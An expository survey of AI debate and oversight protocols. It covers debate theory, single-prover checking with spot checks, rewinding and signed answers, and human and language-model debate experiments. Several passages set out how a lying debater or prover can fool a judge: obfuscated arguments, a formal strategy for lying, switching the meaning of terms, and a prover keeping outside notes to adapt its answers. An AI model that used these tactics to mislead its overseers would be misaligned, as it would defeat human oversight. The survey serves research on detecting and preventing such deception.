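Besides stability, Irving listed two requirements: the argument must be compact, and Alice must be able to answer the questions it raises. Without the last requirement, one could rewrite any problem in terms of polynomials, as in sum-check, and obtain as much independent evidence as one liked, but neither debater could work out the answers that made up this evidence.

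How much these exclusions matter depends on how often honest debaters can find a stable argument, which nobody has measured. Barnes thought it plausible that they usually can. The honest players in her own experiments may have lost because they relied on single chains of reasoning when they could have used several independent ones. She also mentioned a likely exception, suggested by Paul Christiano. A model might learn to translate a language from raw text, without seeing any translations, and have no compact argument that a particular translation is right.

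Her other hope was for a protocol that takes into account what the debaters understand. A mathematician who reads a long proof can often tell quickly whether a lemma is true, and so would find the faulty part if there were one. In the factoring example, neither side has such understanding. The sensitivity protocol rejects both cases. The lower bound does not show that every protocol must do so, because it applies only when Bob can learn about the subclaims solely by asking the oracle. The mathematician relies on knowledge of the subject instead. Li and colleagues' open questions include a similar idea, which is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

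## Checking without an honest opponent

In the sensitivity protocol, a judge with enough computing power could do Bob's job. The other debate protocols need an honest debater whose abilities are close to the liar's. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues worry about this requirement because training may not reward truthfulness in every setting. Guan and colleagues add that people most need oversight when they don't know whether they can trust any AI system.

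A judge can use sum-check, or proofs based on it, to check a computation without an opponent if the computation is written out in full. Checking becomes difficult when the computation consults an oracle.

### What the opponent saves

Suppose an oracle answers "yes" or "no" for every string of 50 zeros and ones, and the claim is that it always answers "no". In a debate, anyone who disputes the claim has to name a string with the answer "yes", and the judge checks it with one query. If the claim is false, the honest side may have to go through all of the roughly 10¹⁵ strings to find such a string.

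Suppose there is no opponent, and an honest prover can convince the judge of a claim when every answer is "no". Changing the answer for one random string to "yes" makes the claim false, but a liar can still send the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the change. The judge can notice the change only by querying that string, and a judge who makes a million queries has about a one-in-a-billion chance of querying it. The judge therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one.

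Sum-check would expose the liar if the judge had a formula for the answers, but an oracle provides none. A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true whatever oracle the judge and the provers may query. The debate theorem for PSPACE relativizes because bisection works with any oracle, but IP = PSPACE, whose proof relies on the kind of formula sum-check needs, does not. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites a 1994 proof that IP = PSPACE fails with probability 1 when the oracle is a random function.

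Irving and Marshall argued in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, since the oracle may stand for human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula. Guan and colleagues give another reason, that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have. Taken literally, the requirement covers every conceivable oracle and every way of using one, so researchers who want to do without an opponent have had to relax it.

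### When every answer matters

Without an oracle, computationally sound proofs let a judge check any polynomial-time computation against a liar with limited computing power. Barbara and colleagues showed that this does not extend to oracles in general. For every time limit *T*, there is a computation of about *T* steps, with queries to a random oracle, that no single-prover protocol can check unless the judge's queries also grow in proportion to *T*. This holds even if the protocol has many rounds, the judge has polynomial time for everything else, and the liar can make only a limited number of queries.

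Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if the output depends on every answer, the judge has to check every answer. Suppose a contract has a million passages, the claim is that a lawyer would approve all of them, and one random passage is bad. The liar runs the honest prover's program and feeds it a false approval for that passage. A judge who asks the lawyer about *m* passages finds the bad one with probability at most *m*/1,000,000, and otherwise sees exactly what an honest prover would have shown. To accept good contracts at least two thirds of the time and bad ones at most one third, the judge must ask about at least 333,333 passages.

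Limiting the liar's computing power doesn't help, because this lie takes no more work than the honest strategy. An honest opponent helps by naming the bad passage, so the lawyer reads only that one. The lower bound assumes unpredictable answers, so a judge who can guess which passages of a contract are likely to be bad may need fewer questions.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed considering only computations that tolerate some wrong answers. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the result of a majority vote stays the same until 17 answers change, so ε can be as high as 16/99, or about 16 per cent. In the contract example, a single changed answer can change the output.

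When later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer may change the questions that follow. The definition then counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked.

To defend a false output, a liar must record wrong answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions. The judge can pick entries at random and compare them with the oracle's answers. In the 99-paper example, each check has at least a 17/99 chance of finding a wrong answer, so the chance that 25 checks find none is less than 1 per cent.

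Spot checks work only if the liar has already settled on a list of answers. A liar who chooses each answer after hearing which one the judge wants to check can answer every check truthfully. The simplest remedy is for the prover to send the whole list before any checks. A computer then uses the list to rerun the rest of the computation. This saves people's time, but the computer does about as much work as the original computation, excluding the oracle's part.

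Chen and colleagues have two ways to avoid reading the whole list. The first works against liars with unlimited computing power. As in sum-check, the prover answers a series of questions, which here expose any list too far from one that would give the claimed output. The judge then requests a few entries, checks the answers with the oracle, and asks for a proof that the computation leads to those questions. If the questions depend on earlier answers, that proof involves the oracle too. The prover therefore sends a checksum for each level of questions at the start, and the protocol works back from the last level to the first. The checksums stop a liar from using slightly different lists at different levels.

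In the second way, the prover sends a hash of the list, as in Kilian's protocol, and later reveals the entries the judge picks. This takes less of the judge's time but is sound only against liars with limited computing power.

In the following table, ℓ is the number of oracle queries in the computation, *D* is the number of layers in its circuit, *d* is the number of levels of dependent questions, and *n* is the input length. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and the overhead of reducing the error. The honest prover runs in polynomial time.

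| Assumption | Liar's power | Judge's time | Judge's queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust, questions fixed in advance | unlimited | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε | *D* |
| robust, questions may depend on answers | unlimited | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | *d*/ε | *dD* |
| robust, questions may depend on answers | bounded | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε | constant |
| oracle is a low-degree polynomial | bounded | *n* | 1 | logarithmic factors only |

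The term εℓ*D* means that the judge's computer must perform many steps in the first two protocols. With a million questions, 100 layers and ε = 0.1, the term is ten million steps, and the judge needs about ten queries. The judge may treat the computation as less robust than it is by using a smaller ε. With ε = 0.0001, the term falls to 10,000 steps, but the judge needs about 10,000 queries. If each query takes a lawyer's time, the ten million computer steps cost much less than the extra queries.

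### Is human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn deserves little trust. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy protects against stray mistakes. But in a chain where every step is necessary, it roughly doubles the number of spot checks needed, because a liar has to misreport only about half the votes on one step.

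Spot checks are easier on an honest prover who has to predict what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent can point to a single misprediction in a million steps. Eighty spot checks would hit it less than once in ten thousand runs. But the judge rejects after a single mismatch, so a prover who mispredicts 1 per cent of the answers would fail about 55 per cent of the time.

Spot checks, like debate, do not correct a bias that many human answers share, because a list that reproduces the bias will pass. Irving notes that both his institute's safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

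### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The last row of the table replaces the robustness requirement with an assumption that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes the questions as a polynomial *G* and the answers as a polynomial *F*, and commits to both with a cryptographic fingerprint. If every answer is right, *F*(*u*) equals the oracle's answer to *G*(*u*) at every point *u*. If even one is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a few points. The judge can therefore check the answers by choosing a random *u* and querying the oracle once.

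The oracle has to answer at points that correspond to no real question, so a person cannot serve as one. A database can be extended to such points. If it holds 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1, the line 3 + 2X fits both entries and has the value 23 at X = 10. With a million entries, the value at a random point generally depends on all of them. Whoever runs the database has to calculate that value, and the judge has to trust the result.

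Guan and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Aaronson and Wigderson that the single-prover theorem, IP = PSPACE, still holds relative to an oracle if the protocol may use a low-degree extension of that oracle. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Rewinding the prover

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to hold a lying prover to one list with less work. If the prover is an AI model running on the judge's computer, the judge can save its state and restore it later. The judge lets the prover compute its list, saves the state, and asks for one entry. It then restores the saved state and asks for another. The restored state contains no record of earlier questions, so each reply depends only on that state and the current question. The replies therefore form a fixed list, which nobody has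 to send or hash.

A restored prover is like one of the isolated copies in cross-examination, except that no opponent examines the list. Guan and colleagues show that any protocol with several provers who cannot communicate also works with a single prover that the judge rewinds. But rewinding does not replace robustness, because a liar in the contract example could still commit to a list with a single false approval, which the judge would have to search for.

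Their protocol for robust computations has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and encodes its transcript, including the oracle's answers, so that any two different transcripts have encodings that differ in many places.
2. By reading a few places of the encoding, the judge checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The judge picks some oracle queries at random, reads the recorded questions and answers, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

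With ε = 0.1, one run uses 18 oracle queries and accepts a lying prover at most a third of the time. Repeating the run reduces the error. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation, plus a small amount for the spot checks. The judge reads the circuit once in advance and can reuse that work for every input. Its time for each input is then proportional to *n* + *m* + 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where *n* and *m* are the numbers of input and output bits. For a thousand bits of input and output together and ε = 0.1, that sum is 1,010, even if the circuit has a billion gates.

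These guarantees hold even if a lying prover has unlimited computing power, but the prover must have no memory outside the state that the judge restores. A model that could leave notes in a file could look up the earlier questions and adapt its answers to them. The saved state must also include any random numbers the prover uses. The theory doesn't count the work of saving and restoring, though for a real model each restoration means copying its state.

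### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task adapted from the image experiment in the 2018 debate paper. They trained a network to guess a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right for 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel views. The oracle reports whether the network's guess for a given view matches a proposed digit. The computation queries the oracle on many views of one image and takes the majority answer.

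The judge made a median of about 76 oracle queries across the whole range from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) views, with a chance of error below 2⁻⁴⁰. The query count stayed flat because ε stayed near 0.31. At that value, 77 spot checks miss every wrong answer with probability (1 − 0.31)⁷⁷, or about 2⁻⁴¹.

| Views | Judge's queries | Direct evaluation | Judge's time, relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time, relative to direct evaluation |
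|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 238 microseconds | 4 times | 65 times |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The judge's computer saved time only above about seven million views. Direct evaluation was unusually fast here because the program looked up the network's answers in a table. If every answer required running a large model or asking a person, the queries would take up most of the time, and the protocol would save time on much smaller computations. The honest prover's overhead of about 60 times would shrink for the same reason.

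The experiment is better evidence about how much work the protocol takes than about whether it is useful. Guan and colleagues point out that the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these circuits did neither. The researchers also selected 50 images whose smallest circuits had an ε of at least 1/8.

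Their second experiment had no oracle and used Flock, an existing system for proving large batches of evaluations of the BLAKE3 hash function. Flock's prover hashes its long messages to show that it has not changed them. Guan and colleagues kept the underlying protocol but replaced this hashing with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest batch, of about a million evaluations, the prover took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

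Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. A liar can try to forge a Flock proof again and again in private, so the system's default setting makes an attack take about 2¹²⁸ operations. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run, with the judge watching, so an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ is acceptable. The prover also skips the hashing and finishes encoding only the parts the judge asks for.

### Robustness and sensitivity

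Robustness is a stronger condition than low sensitivity. Suppose a conclusion rests on *q* answers to fixed questions, and overturning it takes more than ε*q* changes. We can give each answer a weight of 1/(ε*q*). Any set of changes that overturns the conclusion has more than ε*q* members, so its total weight exceeds 1, as the definition of sensitivity requires. The weights of all the answers add up to *q* × 1/(ε*q*) = 1/ε, so the sensitivity is at most 1/ε.

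For the 99 papers, the smallest set that can overturn the conclusion has 17 members, so giving every paper a weight of 1/17 makes the total 99/17, or 5.8. The actual sensitivity is 3.9, because only the 66 supporting papers need any weight. The difference grows with depth. In the three-level version, 4,913 wrong answers among the 970,299 pieces of evidence, or 0.5 per cent, can overturn the conclusion. Uniform spot checks need about 900 questions for a 99 per cent chance of finding one of them, while the sensitivity protocol needed about 270.

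A conclusion can have low sensitivity without being robust. If one of a hundred answers decides the conclusion and the others are irrelevant, the sensitivity is 1, and a judge who knows which answer matters needs only one query. But changing that one answer, 1 per cent of the total, overturns the conclusion.

The protocols also behave differently when their conditions fail. The sensitivity protocol rejects any argument that is too delicate, so a liar gains nothing by using one. The robustness protocols assume a value of ε without testing it. If 49 of the 99 papers support a claim, a liar can claim a majority by changing one answer, and 25 spot checks will miss the change about three times in four. Guan and colleagues could calculate ε exactly for their images because they had every answer. A judge who cannot ask every question needs another reason to believe the computation is robust.

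### Signed answers

A judge can also do without the opponent by trusting whoever supplies the oracle's answers. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) reached this solution in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* while working on privacy. In one of their examples, a company wants to convince a partner that a new drug molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. They proved that no protocol can do this for every oracle, even if the partner has enough time to run the tests. Even with an honest opponent, the partner can verify a test result only by requesting the test, which means naming the molecule.

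The obstacle disappears if the laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers. The prover runs the computation and collects the signed results, which anyone with the laboratory's public key can check without repeating a test. Checking the whole record is then an ordinary computation without an oracle, so the prover can give a short, computationally sound proof that a valid record exists while keeping the record secret. The judge makes no oracle queries and the computation need not be robust, so this method works even for the contract with a million passages.

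The signer must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. Chiesa and colleagues suggest trusted hardware for a database or a model, and signatures from the physician or the laboratory when the oracle is a person or an experiment. Their proof also assumes that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

The honest prover needs a signature on every answer the computation uses. This is easy for a database, but for the contract, the lawyer would have to read and sign off on all million passages, which is the work that oversight was supposed to avoid. In debate and in the spot-checking protocols, a model can predict the lawyer's answers, and she judges only the passages that come up in the dispute or the checks.

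| Route | What has to be true | What a liar can exploit if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | one debater is honest and can follow the whole computation | nobody points out the false step |
| Spot checks with checksums | the computation is robust | a few wrong answers change the output |
| Spot checks with a hash function | the computation is robust, and the hash function is secure | a few wrong answers, or changes to the list after the judge picks entries |
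| Low-degree oracle | the oracle follows a polynomial, and the cryptography is secure | a wrong answer that a random point does not reveal |
| Rewinding | the computation is robust, and the prover has no outside memory | a few wrong answers, or replies adapted to earlier questions |
| Signed answers | the signer is honest, and the cryptography is secure | false answers with valid signatures |

All the single-prover protocols in the table, like doubly-efficient debate, require an honest prover to carry out the entire computation. Prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity protocol let Alice write out only the disputed branch, provided she can answer the questions along it without working through everything below it.

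## Experiments with people and language models

Theorems about debate assume an honest side that carries out its strategy without mistakes. Since 2018, researchers have tested people and language models in debates where one side argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is therefore the share of debates that the honest side wins. The results give much less information about how hard the honest side had to work.

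### Physics questions at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they held at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood physics debated, standing in for very capable AI systems, and someone who knew much less judged. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters argue whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because the judge has to cope with unfamiliar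 and confusing concepts.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to collect many verdicts through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, but the workers there tended to rush. Even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, the right side did not win reliably. The liar ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or asked new ones, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

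Barnes explained the difficulty in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem cannot know which accusation to follow up. The debaters do know, so they should choose the next topic, but a liar who could choose freely would keep moving the debate to irrelevant points until it ended in a draw. The rules were therefore changed so that whoever chose the next topic lost a small part of their score. An honest debater makes up the loss by reaching a real flaw and winning, while a liar who attacks a correct argument loses points without ever finding a flaw.

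The team, which continued its work in 2020, made several such changes as liars found new ways to win.

| What the liar did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Each round concerns one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Made statements that were each true but misleading together | The honest side can dispute whether the statements support the answer |
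| Prolonged the debate by returning to irrelevant points | Choosing the next topic costs part of the score |
| Used a term in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed | The score depends on the probabilities that each side states |

An argument about an iceberg with air inside, floating in a tub, shows why cross-examination was necessary. The liar said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't have to overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, it doesn't displace more. The liar could switch to whichever meaning suited the step being challenged. In cross-examination, the honest debater asks an isolated copy of the liar what "the iceberg" meant, and either answer makes one step false.

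People cannot be copied, so the experiments used replays instead. If a debater's answer about a term surprised the opponent, the two went back to where the term first appeared and replayed the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep going back.

The change in scoring also removed an advantage for the liar. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the liar says 99.99 per cent. If the higher figure wins whenever the claim is true, the liar wins 98 per cent of the time. If each side's score is instead the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the liar scores 0.03 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and 7.6 points less when it is false, which averages to about 0.12 points less.

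### Where the new rules failed

The new rules did not help when the honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was convinced that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and a longer jet. When arguing the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

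Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on judges finding the argument about perpetual motion more convincing. They expected judges in an unfamiliar field to be better at deciding one small claim than at weighing two large arguments.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had recruited judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as they could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, meaning an argument whose flaw neither side can find. They wrote out examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step.

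They also used formal logic to describe their general strategy for lying. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which requires determining whether A is true. The liar then supports "A" with a similarly uncertain statement B, by claiming "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. The liar supports "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement. After ten such levels, there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. To find it, the honest side must determine whether a statement is true at each level, while the liar only has to pick suitable statements.

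Barnes and colleagues describe a similar problem with counting. Suppose both debaters can count objects exactly in short intervals but can only estimate the number in long ones. They know the exact total for a long interval made up of 1,024 short ones, and the liar claims 64 more than that. The liar splits the excess between the two halves, so each estimate is about 32 too high. The honest debater can't tell which half contains more of the excess, so it picks one, and the excess halves again. After ten rounds, the debate reaches a short interval where the liar's figure is only 1/16 too high on average. Because counts are whole numbers, the figure is usually exactly right, and the liar wins.

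These debates are case studies, and Barnes and colleagues did not report how often the honest side won. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that liars can use obfuscation in general. The team had built and examined several obfuscated arguments and concluded that a liar could become good at making them with practice. Barnes thought she might notice a suspicious argument in mechanics, but not in quantum physics.

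Barnes later thought that independent lines of evidence might have helped the honest side, but nobody repeated the debates using them. We therefore can't tell from the debates whether the honest side struggled because of the questions or because of its tactics.

### Equal search over pixels

In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued by revealing pixels instead of using words, so both sides could be given exactly the same computing budget. Both programs saw a handwritten digit. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. The programs could not lie about a pixel, but they could mislead the judge by choosing which ones to reveal.

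Before each move, a program searched 10,000 simulated continuations of the game and checked the judge's reaction at the end of each. The table averages the results over games in which the honest side moved first and games in which it moved second.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar must name a digit first | Honest side wins if the liar may change digits |
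|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

With the same computing budget, the rules greatly affected how often the honest side won. A liar who doesn't have to name a digit wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and can change plans in response to the honest side's pixels. Under this rule, an honest side that had to move first won only 51 per cent of four-pixel games.

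The game allowed the programs to reveal only bright pixels, which also helped the liar. Many successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest program could have disproved an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but it was not allowed to.

Neither side searched more than a small fraction of the game. If an image has 100 bright pixels, there are about 860 billion ways to reveal six of them in order. The honest side therefore did well with a limited search, but Irving and colleagues gave the liar the same limit. The experiment doesn't show how much more search a liar would need to win, or how little the honest side would need to keep doing well.

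Irving and colleagues also tried the idea informally with people, who argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game. If the honest debater says a small rectangle contains a green eye, the liar has to invent something else that is green and fits everything around it, while the honest debater only has to describe the picture.

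### Stories that only the debaters can read

The next large experiments returned to the kind of question the OpenAI team had set aside. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

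"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, completed 413 sessions. Judges chose correctly in 84 per cent of the 154 debates between people and in 74 per cent of the 96 consultancies with a human expert.

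Michael and colleagues mention in passing, when describing their procedure, that the liar often took longer to write a statement. They hid each statement until both debaters had finished, because the judge could otherwise have guessed from the delay who was lying. The delay fits the idea that lying takes more work than honesty, at least when both sides have the same story in front of them, but a liar might also take longer out of hesitation.

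The honest side lost mainly through its own mistakes and the judge's. In 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, or about 11 of 24, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38 per cent, the judge missed the honest debater's clear argument, and in 25 per cent the judge stopped after a single round. In two debates, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. A debate could have more than one of these causes.

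An honest debater in this experiment has a fairly easy job. The stories average about 28,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, which most people can read in around twenty minutes. A false answer normally conflicts with some passage in the text, which a debater who has read the story can look for and quote. No debater has to find one false step among a thousand plausible ones, so the 84 per cent accuracy is not evidence about obfuscated arguments.

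Michael and colleagues add that the liars may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. To find these missed chances in the transcripts, a reader would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. An honest side that beats these liars might lose to someone with much more practice at lying.

### When both sides get stronger

Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in place of the human experts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions from the same collection and having language models argue both sides. Of the 30 people who applied to be judges, 21 passed the test phase, and they gave 953 verdicts in the main part of the study.

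| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | language models | 76% | 54% |

In the first study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people seems to have helped judges in debates and hurt them in consultancies, although the differences between the two settings were not statistically significant. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4, because GPT-4 lied badly. It also debated poorly, repeating quotations and seldom answering its opponent's points. Later models may be much better at both lying and debating.

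A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate (cited in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*).

Khan and colleagues made their debaters stronger by using more computation. For each argument, a model wrote up to 16 drafts, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Writing 16 drafts takes about 16 times as much computation as writing one. The researchers also tried having a model criticise and revise its arguments, but this helped less than choosing among drafts.

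They then held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of this extra work. From the results they calculated ratings like those of chess players, with one rating for a debater when it argues for correct answers and another for when it argues for wrong ones. If the honest side's rating is *C* and the liar's is *I*, the predicted chance that the honest side wins is:

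1/(1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400))

Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as both sides became more persuasive. With consultants, by contrast, more drafts made those arguing for the wrong answer relatively more convincing. Khan and colleagues suggest that language models already argue well for correct answers after their usual training on human ratings, which leaves more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate, an opponent can answer those improved arguments.

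The formula also gives a rough estimate of how unequal debaters would fare. An honest side that wins 76 per cent of its debates against a copy of itself has a lead of about 200 points. A liar rated 200 points above that copy would win half the debates, and one rated 400 points above would win about three quarters. The estimate treats skill as a single number, and a much stronger liar might use kinds of argument that none of the rated debaters tried. Still, it shows that enough extra skill on the other side cancels the advantage of being right.

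The tournament included matches between debaters that used different numbers of drafts, but these debaters also used different language models, and the choice of model affected their persuasiveness most. The ratings therefore don't show how many drafts an honest debater needs to do as well as a dishonest one that writes sixteen. Measuring that would require an experiment that uses the same model on both sides and varies only the number of drafts each side writes.

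Two other features of the experiment favour the honest side. First, a tool marks genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a liar could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Second, the models' training on human ratings inclines them towards honesty, so they may be worse liars than a model trained to deceive. Picking the most persuasive draft makes a debater better at pleasing a judge, but it is far from a thorough search for the best possible lie.

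Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. Finding a good quotation in a short story is a modest search problem, but the models often failed at it even with sixteen attempts.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Debaters may not believe the answer they are assigned to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they appeared to hold than when they argued against them. The study takes this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But arguing against their own positions could lead the models to write more elaborate, higher-quality arguments.

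This is indirect evidence about the cost of honesty. If a model believes something false, the advantage goes to the wrong answer. Being more persuasive also does not mean being able to refute a particular lie, which may require a search that conviction does not shorten.

The judges in the story experiments began with no opinion, since they knew nothing about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims, where judges may already have made up their minds. All five types of judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The most accurate judges were language models playing particular people. They were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. An honest debater can therefore succeed outside fiction, although even these judges got more than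 a fifth of their verdicts wrong.

In all these experiments, the debaters wrote ordinary arguments and the judge read the whole exchange, so none of them followed the newer protocols. Guan and Hou's small models did not learn to play prover-estimator debate the way the theory predicts, so it is unclear whether models can learn, through training, the strategy that keeps an honest estimator's work within bounds.

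### When the judge makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues consider a human judge who questions a single language model and may carry out a check incorrectly. The judge accepts the model's claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. An honest model must therefore pass every check, but at each one it may answer badly or the judge may misjudge a good answer. The guaranteed chance that the judge accepts a true claim is the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the model answers well and the chance that the judge then assesses the answer correctly.

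One of their examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time. If a single requirement fails, each check has a 1-in-50 chance of finding it, so the organiser needs 149 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. Suppose instead that the schedule is correct, and that at each check the model has a 98 per cent chance of answering adequately and the organiser has a 98 per cent chance of judging the answer correctly. The chance that the schedule passes all 149 checks is then about one in 400. Even with only ten checks, the organiser would reject a correct schedule a third of the time.

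Going through the 50 requirements once would be better here, but the honest model would still pass only about 13 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting a review can still help if the separate checks are easy enough that people make far fewer mistakes on them.

In a 2020 experiment, Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. This is a problem for any debate that ends with a judgment on a single step, because an honest debater can do all the necessary work, lead the judge to the right step and still lose.

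Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about its answers to difficult questions from two sets, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For some pairs of models, but not all, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the others. In two further tests, they told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defences. The tests involved no people, so they can't be used to estimate how often a human checker would go wrong.

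### Testing whether refutation is hard

In a 2025 exchange about prover-estimator debate, Barnes argued for experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each question, to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably instead of whether it beats another method by a statistically significant margin. Showing a significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. The human judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues fell slightly short of the 90 per cent standard that Barnes's team set in 2019, on questions where refutation is comparatively easy. One person replied to Barnes that most experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments.

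Jacob Pfau suggested a type of question that might detect them. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem that the judge cannot see, and they argue about whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A liar can offer a different proof that is correct, so the honest debater gains nothing by looking for a mistake in it and has to explain why the textbook would more naturally have taken another route. This explanation depends on a mathematician's sense of what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like.

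## Dispute systems in use on blockchains

Some blockchains rely on bisection to protect billions of dollars. Every computer that validates Ethereum, a programmable blockchain, repeats every computation, which makes computing there slow and expensive. A *rollup* runs transactions elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum. An *optimistic* rollup posts each result without a proof, and Ethereum accepts it unless somebody objects before a deadline.

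Arbitrum One is one of these rollups. As Arbitrum explains in its documentation, it settles results in four steps:

1. About once an hour, a *proposer* posts a claim about the result of the latest transactions and backs it with a deposit.
2. For about seven days, anyone can rerun the transactions and, if they get a different result, post a rival claim with a deposit of their own.
3. A contract, which is a program that runs on Ethereum, acts as the judge in a bisection game between the two sides.
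4. The true claim stands, and anyone who backed a false one loses the deposit.

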